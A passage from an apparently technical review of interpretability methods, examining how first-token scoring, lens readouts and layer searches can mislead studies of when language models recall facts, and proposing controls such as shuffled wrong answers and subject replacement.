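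Real relations differ in this way too. The mother and father relations have the two highest collapse rates in the dataset, but an LRE for either one agrees with OLMo-3-7B only 7 per cent of the time. The shared tokens are presumably common given names, each of which covers only a small part of the list. For universities, one token covers 29 answers, and the LRE agrees with the model 59 per cent of the time.

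The collapse rate also weights every answer equally, however many people it applies to, and ignores names that a model might output but that aren't in the dataset. "University" begins the names of 42 per cent of the listed universities, but it was OLMo's top token for 54 of the 91 people, or 59 per cent.

### How an LRE can match the model on universities

Faithfulness compares the LRE's output with the model's own top token, not with the correct university. A formula that output "University" for everybody would therefore agree with the model on 54 of 91 people, or 59 per cent, which equals the reported faithfulness. The LRE may not have matched the model on those same 54 people, but a formula can score 59 per cent without distinguishing one university from another or even using the person's name.

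An LRE can easily behave like this constant formula. Rohweder and colleagues write it as an average over eight reference people:

LRE(s) = average of [ f(s_i) + β·J_i·(s − s_i) ]

Here s_i is the hidden state for reference person i, f(s_i) is the final-layer state that the model computes from it, and J_i is the matrix of derivatives of f at s_i. The average of the f(s_i) is the same whoever the question is about. If the eight reference people are typical, the model answers "University" for about five of them, so this fixed part probably favours "University". The second part depends on the person, and for most people it only has to leave that token in first place.

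With a small β, the fixed part of the formula dominates, and Rohweder and colleagues note that it then returns much the same answer for every subject. They chose β and the layer separately for each relation, based on faithfulness measured on the same people they scored. For universities, that procedure might well select a formula that ignores the person.

They measured how well the fixed part does alone on four other relations. It gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right playing position for 7 of 24, but got none of 22 capitals right. This is what we would expect if a constant does well where many subjects share an answer. The four relations did not include universities, so the size of the fixed part's contribution there can only be inferred.

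A second readout supports the inference. Rohweder and colleagues built a version of the J-lens that averages derivatives over entities of one type, using the prompt "... is known for", and looked up the token that the model gives as its answer. For the sport a person plays, the median rank was about 17. For the university, it was about 24,000, although faithfulness was 59 per cent. The audit explains such cases by the small number of answers the LRE has to choose from, which allows it to be faithful even when the answer isn't prominent in the subject's hidden state. (Confusion over which person a name denotes also lowers the lens's scores.)

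### Other scoring errors in the same dataset

The audit also found a relation type in which every answer had the same first token. OLMo's tokenizer never merges digits with the space before them, so it splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". When Rohweder and colleagues first scored the birth years and election years of presidents, faithfulness was 1.000 for both because the model and the LRE had each predicted a space. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

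Even the corrected scores are less precise than they seem. If the first token of 1743 is "174", a match on that token confirms the decade but not the year.

The audit's main result is a rank correlation of 0.74, across 28 relations, between faithfulness and how highly the "known for" readout ranks the model's answer. With the uncorrected values for two mis-scored relations, the correlation would have been 0.42.

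Low collapse rates don't guarantee correct scoring either. In one experiment, Rohweder and colleagues selected 22 countries by checking the model's whole answers for the capital and the largest city, but scored the LRE on first tokens. The model writes São Paulo as "Sao", which begins with a different token, so a right answer counts as a miss. "Delhi" also counts as a miss, because the dataset has "New Delhi". The first token of Palau's capital, Ngerulmud, is the single letter "N", so a bare "N" counts as a hit. These errors roughly cancelled in the totals for the unmodified LRE, but the individual results for these three countries were still wrong.

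### Collisions in chains of reasoning

Numbers and formulas share first tokens as well. Scalena and colleagues counted how often this happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and took the probability of its most likely next token as its confidence. A first-token collision occurs when an answer the model gives at a cut starts with the same token as its final answer but differs in meaning. For mathematics, a program checks whether two expressions are equal, so 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same answer.

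One example comes from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model Qwen3-14B gave 49 as its final answer, and its tokenizer splits that number so that the first token is "4". At one cut, the candidate answers included 420 and 406. A high probability for "4" could then reflect confidence in 420, yet a first-token score would count it as confidence in 49.

The following table shows the share of chains with a collision, in per cent, for three models.

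| Benchmark | Type of answer | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Numbers and formulas | 10.85 | 11.91 | 11.68 |
| AIME 2025 | Numbers | 0.82 | 56.67 | 12.10 |
| ZebraLogic | Solutions to logic puzzles | 2.99 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.24 |

Collisions are rare on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is the letter of an option. MATH-500 has many more, and Scalena and colleagues attribute this to its many answers in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Each model's average collision rate of about 9 per cent mostly reflects MATH-500, which supplied 64 to 79 per cent of the chains.

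Gemma on AIME 2025 is the outlier, with collisions in about 51 of only 90 chains. Scalena and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's habit of giving an intermediate number such as 21 and later writing its final answer as a sum that begins with the same number, "21+56-7=70". The tokenizer could also explain part of the gap between models. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a tokenizer that stored all of them as single tokens would rule out collisions between plain numbers like 49 and 420. The three models differ in both tokenizer and writing habits, so comparing their rates can't separate the two explanations.

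### Keeping only single-token answers

A common remedy is to keep only questions whose correct answer is a single token. The first-token probability then covers every token in the answer. But that token can also begin a longer wrong answer, as "4" begins "49" in Qwen's tokenizer, so the filter doesn't remove every shared first token.

The filter also removes some relations almost completely. With a tokenizer that never merges across spaces, it would remove every university called "University of ..." and every mother or father listed with both a given name and a family name. Relations with one-word answers, such as languages and sports, would lose far less. In Rohweder and colleagues' results, LREs do well on these relations, with a faithfulness of 0.92 for a person's native language and 0.95 for their sport, compared with 0.07 for either parent. Applying the filter to the whole dataset would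 probably make factual recall look more linear, simply because the hard relations would be gone.

Within a relation, the filter probably favours frequent entities, as it does with Nayeem and Rafiei's first names. Two results from the LRE audit suggest that this matters for recall studies. Relations whose answers appear in more of OLMo's training documents tend to have higher faithfulness (rank correlation 0.57). Also, among the 22 countries, the LRE found the capitals of 7 of the 9 in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 added by Rohweder and colleagues, and the added countries are rarer in text.

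Both results concern how often a name appears in text. When Rohweder and colleagues instead measured how readily the model outputs the answer's first token after a generic opening, they found it almost unrelated to faithfulness (−0.11). The benefit may therefore come from familiarity with the entity, not from a common first token. Neither result tests the filter itself, which would require scoring the same relation with and without its longer answers.

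The effect of the tokenizer is better documented, because it has already changed which relations researchers could study. Hernandez and colleagues scored presidents' birth and election years for GPT-J but left both relations out for LLaMA-13B, whose tokenizer splits years into digits, so the first token of almost every answer would have been "1". Rohweder and colleagues also excluded both year relations for one of the Qwen models, which left 26 relations instead of 28. A filter that keeps only single-token answers would similarly remove different answers for different models, so two models would be tested on different questions. A researcher could avoid this by keeping only answers that are a single token in every model, but that would exclude many answers. Of the first names that were a single token in at least one of Nayeem and Rafiei's 12 tokenizers, only 18 per cent were a single token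 in all of them.

The evidence that single-token filters bias comparisons between languages is weaker. In the Vinson Massif example, BLOOM's tokenizer splits the Chinese name for Antarctica, so a single-token filter would remove the question in Chinese whether or not it kept the English version. The researcher would then have to drop the fact in every language or compare languages on different facts. Wang and colleagues' dataset has 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Counting the one-token answers in each language would measure the bias directly, but none of the results above includes such a count.

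Scalena and colleagues use a narrower filter, which removes only cases where answers share a first token, so a long answer such as "Harvard University" could stay. They acknowledge that their sample still leans towards "tokenization-distinguishable" answers. In the LRE dataset, the same rule would remove 31 of the 69 universities and 61 per cent of the mothers. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that researchers need to score complete answers where names unavoidably share a beginning.

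## The layer at which each token of an answer appears

Reading the layers at every position of an answer gives each token its own onset layer. Gupta and colleagues compared these onsets for facts from the 9,218-fact MQuAKE dataset, grouped by whether the answer has one, two or three tokens. At each answer position, they used the tuned lens to track the rank of the token that the model finally predicts, keeping only the prompts where this prediction was correct.

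Restricting the analysis to correct answers means that the researcher already knows each answer's length. Without the restriction, a model given "The capital of USA is" might write "New York and it is awesome", and somebody would have to decide where the wrong answer ends. It might also write "the best city in the world", which contains no answer. The restriction also means that every token in the averages reaches rank 1 by the last layer, so every token has an onset.

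### One-, two- and three-token answers

Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers. On average, one-token answers first appear around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and around layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer appears around layer 25 in both models, and the later tokens appear at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token appears around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. By comparison, determiners such as "the" in ordinary text first reach rank 1 around layer 5.

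Gupta and colleagues applied the correctness filter separately at each position, which left very different numbers of prompts:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 1,397 | 1,868 |
| First of two | 353 | 1,086 |
| Second of two | 2,085 | 2,378 |
| First of three | 409 | 353 |
| Second of three | 846 | 756 |
| Third of three | 924 | 724 |

The averages for the first and second tokens therefore describe mostly different facts. In Pythia-6.9B, even if all 353 prompts that passed at the first token also passed at the second, they would make up only 17 per cent of the second-token group. The model therefore got the first token wrong for at least 83 per cent of that group.

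It's hard to say which way this biases the comparison. The first-token group contains facts that the model can start to answer unaided, presumably the better-known ones. If better-known facts appear earlier, the first token would look even later on the remaining facts. But the second-token group also contains cases where the first token is enough to predict the rest, as " New" may be for " York", and the model can complete these without knowing the fact. Averaging both positions over the same 353 or fewer prompts would remove the problem.

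### First and last crossings

These layer numbers are all first crossings, which may come well before the model's prediction stabilizes, as with " New" in the invented Statue of Liberty table. The last crossing is the layer after which the token stays within the threshold.

In tuned-lens readings of 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that 53 per cent of the tokens that actually came next in the text never reached rank 1 at any depth. The other 47 per cent did, but only 39 per cent were at rank 1 at the last layer. About one in six of the tokens that reached rank 1 had therefore lost it by the end.

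Gupta and colleagues avoid the most serious form of this error because they track only tokens that the model finally predicts. But a token that briefly ranks first, drops, and later regains first place still gets an early onset. Very frequent tokens are the most likely to do this, since early layers often rank them highly whatever the question. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues plot the last crossings for the same facts, a measure unaffected by these brief early appearances.

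Gupta and colleagues also ran an early-exit test, which treats the tuned lens's top token at a given layer as the output of a model that stopped there. The score is the share of cases in which this token matches the model's final prediction. If the final token ranks first at layer 10 but not at layer 15, it counts as a match only at layer 10, whereas its onset stays at layer 10 whatever happens in later layers. They used the test to check that early layers match the final prediction more often for categories of token that are easy to predict. The test therefore supports their general claim about easy and hard tokens more directly than it supports the comparison between positions in an answer. It also uses the same tuned lens as the onsets, so it can't reveal an error in the lens.

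### Why the first token appears late

Gupta and colleagues argue that the first token is the hardest to compute because it sets the direction of the whole answer. They suggest that the first token of a longer answer appears at a later layer than a one-token answer because the model must also plan for the tokens that follow. If the model does some of that planning while it computes the first token, less computation remains at the later positions.

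Later tokens may be easy to predict simply because the earlier ones are already in the text. In one case from *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" is the top prediction from the first of the model's 12 layers. This requires having learned a famous name, but not the answer to any question about Lincoln. The same pattern occurs in translation, where there is no fact to recall. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) looked for the best layer at which to stop for each piece of a word and found, in several languages, that the first piece tends to need more layers than the rest.

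The two explanations overlap, since Gupta and colleagues also describe the later tokens as easier once the first is given. They predict different results for answers such as "University of Chicago". The first token there is common to many universities, and the model does not have to choose among them until " Chicago". If depth reflects how hard the choice is, " Chicago" should appear late even though it is the third token. An average over all three-token answers mixes such names with names like "New York City", where the first token narrows the choice much more. Experiments that supply a different first token can test how much of the answer the first token determines.

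Gupta and colleagues also examined the answers that models got wrong, using another language model, Gemini 2.5, to decide whether each wrong output stated a fact and where the answer ended. In all four models, the last token of a two- or three-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first. Since the model had written these answers in full, each one should contribute a reading at every position, so the difference between positions probably doesn't come from averaging over different facts.

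In this check, multi-token wrong answers no longer took more layers on average than one-token ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token takes less effort when the model recalls something false. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the idea that anticipating later tokens takes extra layers, because a model that answers "New York" has to produce two tokens in order whether the answer is right or wrong.

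Long correct answers may instead appear at later layers because the facts behind them are less familiar to the model. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so one-token answers are on average more common than three-token ones, and the facts behind them may be more familiar. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model OLMo recalls it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from rarely viewed and often viewed Wikipedia pages, and finds that models had stored the rare facts nearly as often as the popular ones but had much more trouble recalling them directly. Both results concern accuracy, and neither shows that popular facts appear at earlier layers.

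Frequency is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the translation study, more frequent parts of speech did not consistently need fewer layers. Punctuation made up only 0.12 per cent of the words but had the lowest average exit layer.

How sharply an answer becomes readable also depends on the kind of answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models about 2,256 facts whose answers were countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the hidden states at the last position of the prompts that had received that answer. A new question counts as readable at a layer if its hidden state there is closer to the average for the model's answer than to the average for any other answer of the same kind. The share of readable questions jumped at a single layer, between 47 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. The jump was 41 to 52 percentage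 points for countries, cities and languages, but 7 to 19 for sports.

If one-token answers in MQuAKE cover a different mix of relations from longer answers, a difference in average onset could reflect the relations rather than the length. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to compare equally common answers within one relation, such as one-token and two-token city names. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence that onset differs between token positions is much stronger than the evidence that long answers are harder to recall.

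### Answers that never appear

Gao (2026) goes further in *MechLens*, arguing from late onsets that factual knowledge stays implicit through the intermediate layers and "crystallizes" abruptly at the end. For each of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, Gao used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the first token of the correct answer enters the top 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9 per cent of these tokens did not enter the top 10 at any intermediate layer, compared with 93.4 per cent in Pythia-6.9B but only about 27 per cent in Mistral-7B.

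Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Gao kept the questions that the models get wrong. If an answer never reaches the top 10, the method assigns it the last layer, the same value as for an answer that first reaches the top 10 there. Many of the 85.9 per cent could therefore be answers that Qwen would not give at all. In the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, Qwen picked the correct option for only 22 per cent of the questions. Every question on history, psychology and weather received the value 28, the last layer, which would happen whether the answers first reached the top 10 at that layer or never did.

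Gao's checks don't separate these cases. A tuned lens gave 85.7 per cent, which suggests that the logit lens is not the source of the result. A sentiment task, in which the answer is one of two labels, gave only 0.5 per cent. But a model that has learned the task's format should rank both labels highly whether or not it can recall facts. Removing the questions the model answers wrongly would give a better estimate of how late recalled answers appear.

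### Late appearance and late knowledge

Even for correct answers, a late onset at the last position does not establish when the model recalled the fact, because the information may already be present at another position, such as that of the subject's name. Agarwal (2026) investigated this in *Relation Before Entity* by patching hidden states at both positions.

Agarwal copies a hidden state from one prompt, such as "The capital of Japan is", into another, such as "The capital of France is", and checks whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo". One version copies the state at the country's name, and the other copies the state at the last position. The experiment used 83 records and tested every other layer in four models. The prompts came from eight families, including capitals, official languages, chemical symbols, past tenses and plurals.

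In early and middle layers, patching the country or other entity changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while patching the last position did so in about 2.4 per cent. In late layers, patching the last position changed the answer in 88 to 97 per cent of cases, while patching the entity did so in 2 to 4 per cent.

The table shows where the reversal happened. It also gives two onsets from a related experiment, which patched only the last position. An onset is the first tested layer where the success rate exceeds 40 per cent and stays above it at the next tested layer. For the entity onset, the two prompts name different entities, such as France and Japan. For the relation onset, they differ in the relation, so patching in the state from "The official language of France is" should make the capital prompt output "French".

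| Model | Layers in model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24–26 |

The last position carries information about the kind of answer 10 to 16 layers before it carries the specific answer. When Agarwal copied a state from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about France's capital, copying at the middle layers tended to produce "French" and copying at the late layers "Japanese". In Llama-3-8B, raising the threshold from 20 to 50 per cent moves the relation onset from layer 4 to layer 14, but the entity onset only from layer 18 to layer 20. The relation came first at every threshold in all four models.

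Agarwal concludes that the delay is one of "routing, not delayed knowledge", but the experiment supports the claim about routing better than the claim that knowledge isn't delayed. Patching the country's position at a very early layer is almost the same as replacing the word "France" with "Japan" in the prompt. The model would then answer "Tokyo" even if it looked up the capital much later. *Context Is King* (2026), which also patches entities, includes a control that copies the entity's state into the position next to the entity. In roughly the first fifth of the network, this still changed the answer, so such an early state seems to carry the identity of the word wherever it is placed. Agarwal's early successes therefore show that the model has information about the entity, but not that it has already retrieved the capital.

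Other experiments give better evidence that recall begins at the subject. In causal tracing by Meng and colleagues, restoring a middle-layer state at the subject's last token partly recovered the answer. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds that language models use two sites, one in early layers at the entity's tokens and one in middle to late layers at the last position. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, only the later site is active. The paper interprets the early site as where text-only models recall facts, and suggests that the image models can't use it.

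The shift from one position to the other also occurs in a model that fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced 194 cases in such a model. Restoring states at the subject had the larger effect until about layer 24. Between layers 25 and 28, the effect moved to the masked position where the answer belongs.

These results suggest that the onset at the last position in a left-to-right model mostly reflects when information about the answer arrives there and becomes visible as a token. In Llama-3-8B, Agarwal's entity onset is layer 20, and Gupta and colleagues report about the same layer for the first appearance of one-token answers. The agreement is only suggestive because the two studies used different facts and thresholds. The first token of a longer answer appears about five layers later. Agarwal did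 not separate answers by length, so it is unclear whether the information for long answers arrives later or takes longer to turn into a first token.

There is some evidence that an answer can be present at the last position before a lens ranks its token first. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rana could read the answers to 32 per cent of questions at layer 14 and 71 per cent at layer 15. Choosing among 24 countries is easier than ranking a token first in the whole vocabulary, so this layer is not directly comparable with a token's onset. But Rana also removed from every state the output matrix's directions for the tokens of all 62 answer names, and readability in this model stayed at 94 per cent at 90 per cent of the network's depth. The hidden state therefore contains information about the answer that the logit lens does not use.

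Rana then tested whether the model uses this information. For each wrongly answered question, Rana shifted the hidden state by the average for the right answer minus the average for the answer the model had given. At layers before the onset, this corrected 0 to 1 per cent of the wrong answers. At 90 per cent of the network's depth, it corrected 83 to 97 per cent, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2 to 4 per cent.

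When Rana enlarged the early moves in Llama-3.2-1B to 44 per cent of the state's length, they still corrected at most 4 per cent of the answers, so the small size of the moves does not fully explain the early failures. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the onset and overwrites anything added there earlier, but did not test this. Agarwal's results fit this suggestion, since patches at the last position also had almost no effect in early layers.

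## Early matches that do not reflect recall

Suppose a researcher asks a model who recorded "Let It Be" and finds " The" at rank 1 in the second layer. The answer is "The Beatles", so first-token scoring counts the answer as found. But " The" might rank first at that layer for almost any question, in which case the match is unrelated to the song. A researcher who takes the first match as the onset layer would conclude that the model recalls the fact by the second layer.

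### Frequent tokens

Gupta and colleagues measured how much common tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, read each layer with the tuned lens, and grouped the top-ranked tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25 per cent of the text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions, compared with 33 to 34 per cent at the output. About 80 per cent of those early predictions changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was not among the hundred most common, the model almost always replaced it.

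Gupta and colleagues explain that an early layer has collected little information from the rest of the prompt, and that the best guess without the prompt is a common token. Such guesses are sometimes right. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first in 3.5 per cent of cases before the model's first layer had run, and in 9.0 per cent after it. Before the first layer, the hidden state depends only on the current token and its position. The state over " in" is therefore the same in "The Statue of Liberty is located in" as in any other text with " in" at that position, so a match there can't reflect anything about the statue.

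The tuned lens might exaggerate the pattern, because common tokens also dominate its training. To test this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of the very common token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token. This is some evidence that the pattern comes from the hidden states, although the test changed only one token. The source hardly matters for scoring answers, because a match on a common token is uninformative either way.

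Few names begin with one of the ten most common tokens, apart from titles of films, songs and bands. With a cutoff of rank 100, however, less common first tokens can also match, and " New" or " United" might do so at an early layer for many questions.

### The usual answers to a relation

A model can represent that a question asks for a language before it represents which one. Agarwal's patches from the prompt about Japan's language into the one about France's capital show this. At the layer where such patches transferred the relation best, they produced outputs like "French" in 79 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and outputs like "Japanese" in at most 11 per cent. The state at that layer therefore specifies the relation but rarely the answer. A readout there may well rank several languages highly, and for some countries one of them will be the right answer.

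Gupta and colleagues saw something similar with the tuned lens when the answer had to come from a short list. On multiple-choice questions, the option letters reached the top ranks within the first half of Pythia-6.9B's layers, and the model selected among them later. When the task was to label a text as positive or negative, "positive" ranked higher than "negative" on average until the last layer. A researcher who tested only positive texts would find the correct label very early and could easily mistake this for early classification.

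A model can answer a question correctly without recalling the fact, so keeping only the questions it answers correctly doesn't remove all of these matches. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may complete it with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. It may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows those words. Of the 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, they found 510 that probably rest on shortcuts of this kind. In 365 cases the fact was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised it.

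Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses, and ran causal tracing on each. Recalled facts depended on the middle layers, as Meng and colleagues had found, whereas shortcuts and guesses depended more on late layers at the last position. An average over all correct answers therefore mixes different processes.

### Tokens copied from the prompt

Sometimes the question already contains the answer. In *Silent Dissent*, 7 per cent of the universities asked about have names that contain their city. If a researcher asks where the University of Chicago is and finds " Chicago" at an early layer, the model may just be carrying the word forward from the question.

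The logit lens introduces its own copying error in BLOOM and OPT, where it often returns the current token. This rarely matters at the end of a factual prompt, where the current token is usually something like " in" or " is". It matters more when a study reads the answer at the subject's name. For example, in those two models the lens could rank " Chicago" first in many consecutive layers at the last token of "University of Chicago".

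Names elsewhere in the prompt have an even larger effect. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines models that answer questions with the help of web pages. In one case, a model answered with the football club Newcastle United when it had no page, and with Barcelona when it had one. At layer 35, adding the page raised Barcelona's logit-lens score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96. A match on "Barcelona" in the run with the page shows that the model used the page, and is not evidence of what it had memorised.

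### Word fragments

If a tokenizer splits "Volgograd" after " Vol", a highly ranked " Vol" could equally be the start of "Volvo", "Voltaire" or "Volume". A collapse rate doesn't count this overlap, because it compares an answer only with other answers to the same relation.

Fragments also appear in early layers for no apparent reason. For one multiple-choice prompt, Gupta and colleagues list "anu" and "vo" among the top tokens at the first layer of Llama3-8B. The logit lens is especially prone to this. Most of its top predictions in early layers came from outside the 1,000 most common tokens, while most of the tuned lens's came from within them. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states. If its output there is close to noise, rare tokens will usually rank first because they make up nearly the whole vocabulary.

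The noise is biased towards certain tokens, though. The bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo was several hundred times the difference between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model (0.0068 bits). A token with this much extra weight at a layer can rank highly there for many questions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, avoids the problem by using only the last ten layers for its logit-lens readings.

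### Matching at any layer and under any name

Many studies accept a match at any of several spellings, layers or token positions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) takes the best rank over all spellings of the true answer, with and without a leading space. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) takes the best rank over a band of layers and a span of token positions. Such rules are reasonable because nobody knows beforehand which spelling a model will use or at which layer the answer will appear. But each extra spelling, layer or position adds another chance for a false match.

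If every token were equally likely to appear at every rank, the chance of a false match would be easy to calculate. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, k the lowest rank that counts, and n the number of places searched. If the places are independent,

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − k/V)^n

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a top-10 threshold, 32 layers and 3 variants of the name, n is 96 and the chance of a false match is about 0.75 per cent per question. A study of 1,000 questions would produce seven or eight false matches on average. The last column of the table gives the result of the same search for a token with a 1 per cent chance of entering the top 10 each time.

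| Places searched | n | All tokens equally likely | 1 per cent chance each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 variant | 1 | 0.008% | 1% |
| 32 layers, 1 variant | 32 | 0.25% | 27% |
| 32 layers, 3 variants | 96 | 0.75% | 62% |
| 32 layers, 3 variants, 10 positions | 960 | 7.2% | over 99.9% |

If a study found the right answer for 40 per cent of its questions, the result would look very convincing against a baseline of 0.75 per cent but would be worse than chance against a baseline of 62 per cent.

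The uniform baseline is correct on average over the vocabulary. Each ranking has ten tokens in its top 10, so with a vocabulary of V tokens, the average token appears there with probability 10/V whatever the model does. Individual tokens differ greatly from this average. Pythia-6.9B has a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a uniform model would rank each token first in 0.002 per cent of cases. Gupta and colleagues' figures imply that, at the first layer, the ten most common tokens each ranked first in about 7.5 per cent of cases on average, or 3,750 times as often. The other tokens shared the remaining 25 per cent, averaging about 0.0005 per cent each. The baseline is therefore too strict for most tokens and far too lenient for common ones, and the first tokens of well-known answers are more likely to be common. A question about a place also makes place names in general rank higher, whatever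 their frequency in text.

Independence is also a poor assumption, but it overestimates the rate of false matches. Neighbouring layers produce similar rankings, and if all 32 rankings were identical, searching all of them would be the same as searching one. The 62 per cent in the table is therefore probably too high for a real model, though the true figure could still be many times 0.75 per cent. If all tokens are equally likely, the probability of a match can't exceed n·k/V, which is again 0.75 per cent, however the layers depend on one another. A higher rate of false matches must come from tokens that are more likely than average.

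*Silent Dissent* measured how often, in one model, the name of an unrelated entity of the same kind as the correct one appeared in the top 100. The rate was 2 to 5 per cent. Uniform chance would give at most 0.08 per cent for a single token. Names with several content words have several chances to match, but even three words would raise this to only 0.24 per cent.

The size of the gap matters for studies such as Davide and Collovà (2026), *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. They gave an Italian model questions that contained a false claim and looked at the cases where it went along with the claim. They counted the true answer as present if its token reached the top 10 between layers 19 and 29. With the J-lens, this happened in 25 of 29 cases. If the model's 51,200 tokens were ranked at random in each of the eleven layers, it would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time, so uniform chance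 does not explain the matches. However, the paper does not report how often a wrong answer, such as another painter or composer, would have passed the same test. It does report false positives for a rival method, a classifier trained on the hidden states, on 4 or 5 of 20 controls. Davide and Collovà give no such figure for the lenses because, they argue, a lens produces a rank and not a decision. But a top-10 threshold turns the rank into a decision, so a false-positive rate could be calculated and would be useful.

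In Davide and Collovà's data, counting a match at any layer would date many answers to the part of the network where the readings are least reliable. The true answer first entered the top 10 at a median of 16 per cent of the model's depth, well before layer 19. In the first 35 per cent of the network, the J-lens found six true answers that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens found four that the J-lens missed. Davide and Collovà interpret this two-way disagreement as noise. Between layers 19 and 29, the J-lens found four true answers that the logit lens missed and missed none that the logit lens found. The disagreement there was all in one direction, although a difference of this size could be due to chance.

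### What different controls remove

A better baseline is the hit rate of a wrong answer scored by the same rule, which is subtracted from the right answer's hit rate. If the wrong answer comes from the same relation, such as another capital for a question about a capital, the subtraction removes the boost that the question gives to capitals in general. It also corrects for the search over layers and variants if the wrong answer has as many variants as the right one. A simple way to choose the wrong answers is to shuffle the right ones among the questions. Each answer then serves equally often as target and control, so differences in token frequency cancel in the average.

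A frequency-matched control uses any token that is about as common in text as the answer's first token. It is weaker, because a verb as common as " Paris" gets no boost from a question about capitals, but it is useful when a study compares well-known with obscure entities. In *The Alignment Paradox*, when a model was confidently wrong, the true answer had a median rank of 5 to 6 in a set of mostly well-known facts and 16 or 42, depending on the model, in a set of obscure ones. Obscure names may begin with rarer tokens or with short, common fragments, and comparing their ranks with those of matched tokens would show how much of the gap comes from token frequency.

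One can also keep the answer and replace the subject. If " Paris" ranks as highly after "The capital of Japan is" as after "The capital of France is", its rank is not evidence that the model has recalled France's capital. The comparison uses the same token in both prompts, so it controls for the token's frequency, any bias of the lens towards it, the other words it could begin, and any tendency to favor common answers to the relation.

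*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses this control for models that receive images. It counts how often "dog" outranks "cat" on the parts of an image that show a dog, and subtracts how often it does so on the parts of other images that show a cat. With the logit lens, "dog" came out ahead on the cats as well until about layer 45. Without the second set of images, the reading on the dogs would have looked like successful recognition from early on. The J-lens told the two apart from the first layer. (In three smaller models from another family, the logit lens did better than the J-lens in the late layers.)

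Replacing the subject of a prompt can remove a cue to the answer as well as the fact, depending on the replacement. Saynova and colleagues collected their shortcut cases by putting invented people into the prompts, since a model can't have memorised facts about somebody who doesn't exist. An invented Swedish name in place of Astrid Lindgren would keep the cue in the name, and if "Sweden" still ranks highly, the cue is enough to explain it. A Korean name would remove both the cue and the fact, so the comparison couldn't show which of them had produced the answer. The same problem arises with copying. Replacing "University of Chicago" with "University of Michigan" takes the word "Chicago" out of the prompt, so a copied token would disappear too and be mistaken for recall. To detect copying, the researcher needs a prompt that mentions Chicago but has a different answer.

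Requiring a match to persist across layers removes brief appearances. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the last crossing at rank 1, which it calls settling depth. Agarwal's rule is milder and requires a match at two tested layers in a row. Neither condition removes matches caused by a steady preference for one answer. If a model ranks "positive" first from the middle layers onwards whatever the text, every positive text has an early settling depth. Requiring persistence can also be too strict, because it discards an answer that really was present early and then dropped in rank for a few layers.

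A researcher can avoid searching the layers by choosing one beforehand. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty, always reads at two-thirds of the model's depth, following Gurnee and colleagues' findings about where the J-lens reads best. *Retrieved but Not Read* takes the best rank among several possible first tokens, but it averages over the upper third of the layers, so a match at a single layer can't decide the result.

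### The protocol of *Silent Dissent*

*Silent Dissent* combines several of these precautions. A model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Up to five scripted agents then insist on a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. The study reads the hidden state at the last token before this second answer and looks for the name Spain, the intermediate step, which nobody in the conversation has mentioned.

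The study includes only facts for which the model could complete both steps and the whole statement. The control for each fact is the intermediate entity of another known fact chosen at random from the same category. For a landmark, the control is another country.

1. Split each name into words and drop those with fewer than three letters, along with generic ones such as "University" and "Republic".
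2. Take the first token of each remaining word.
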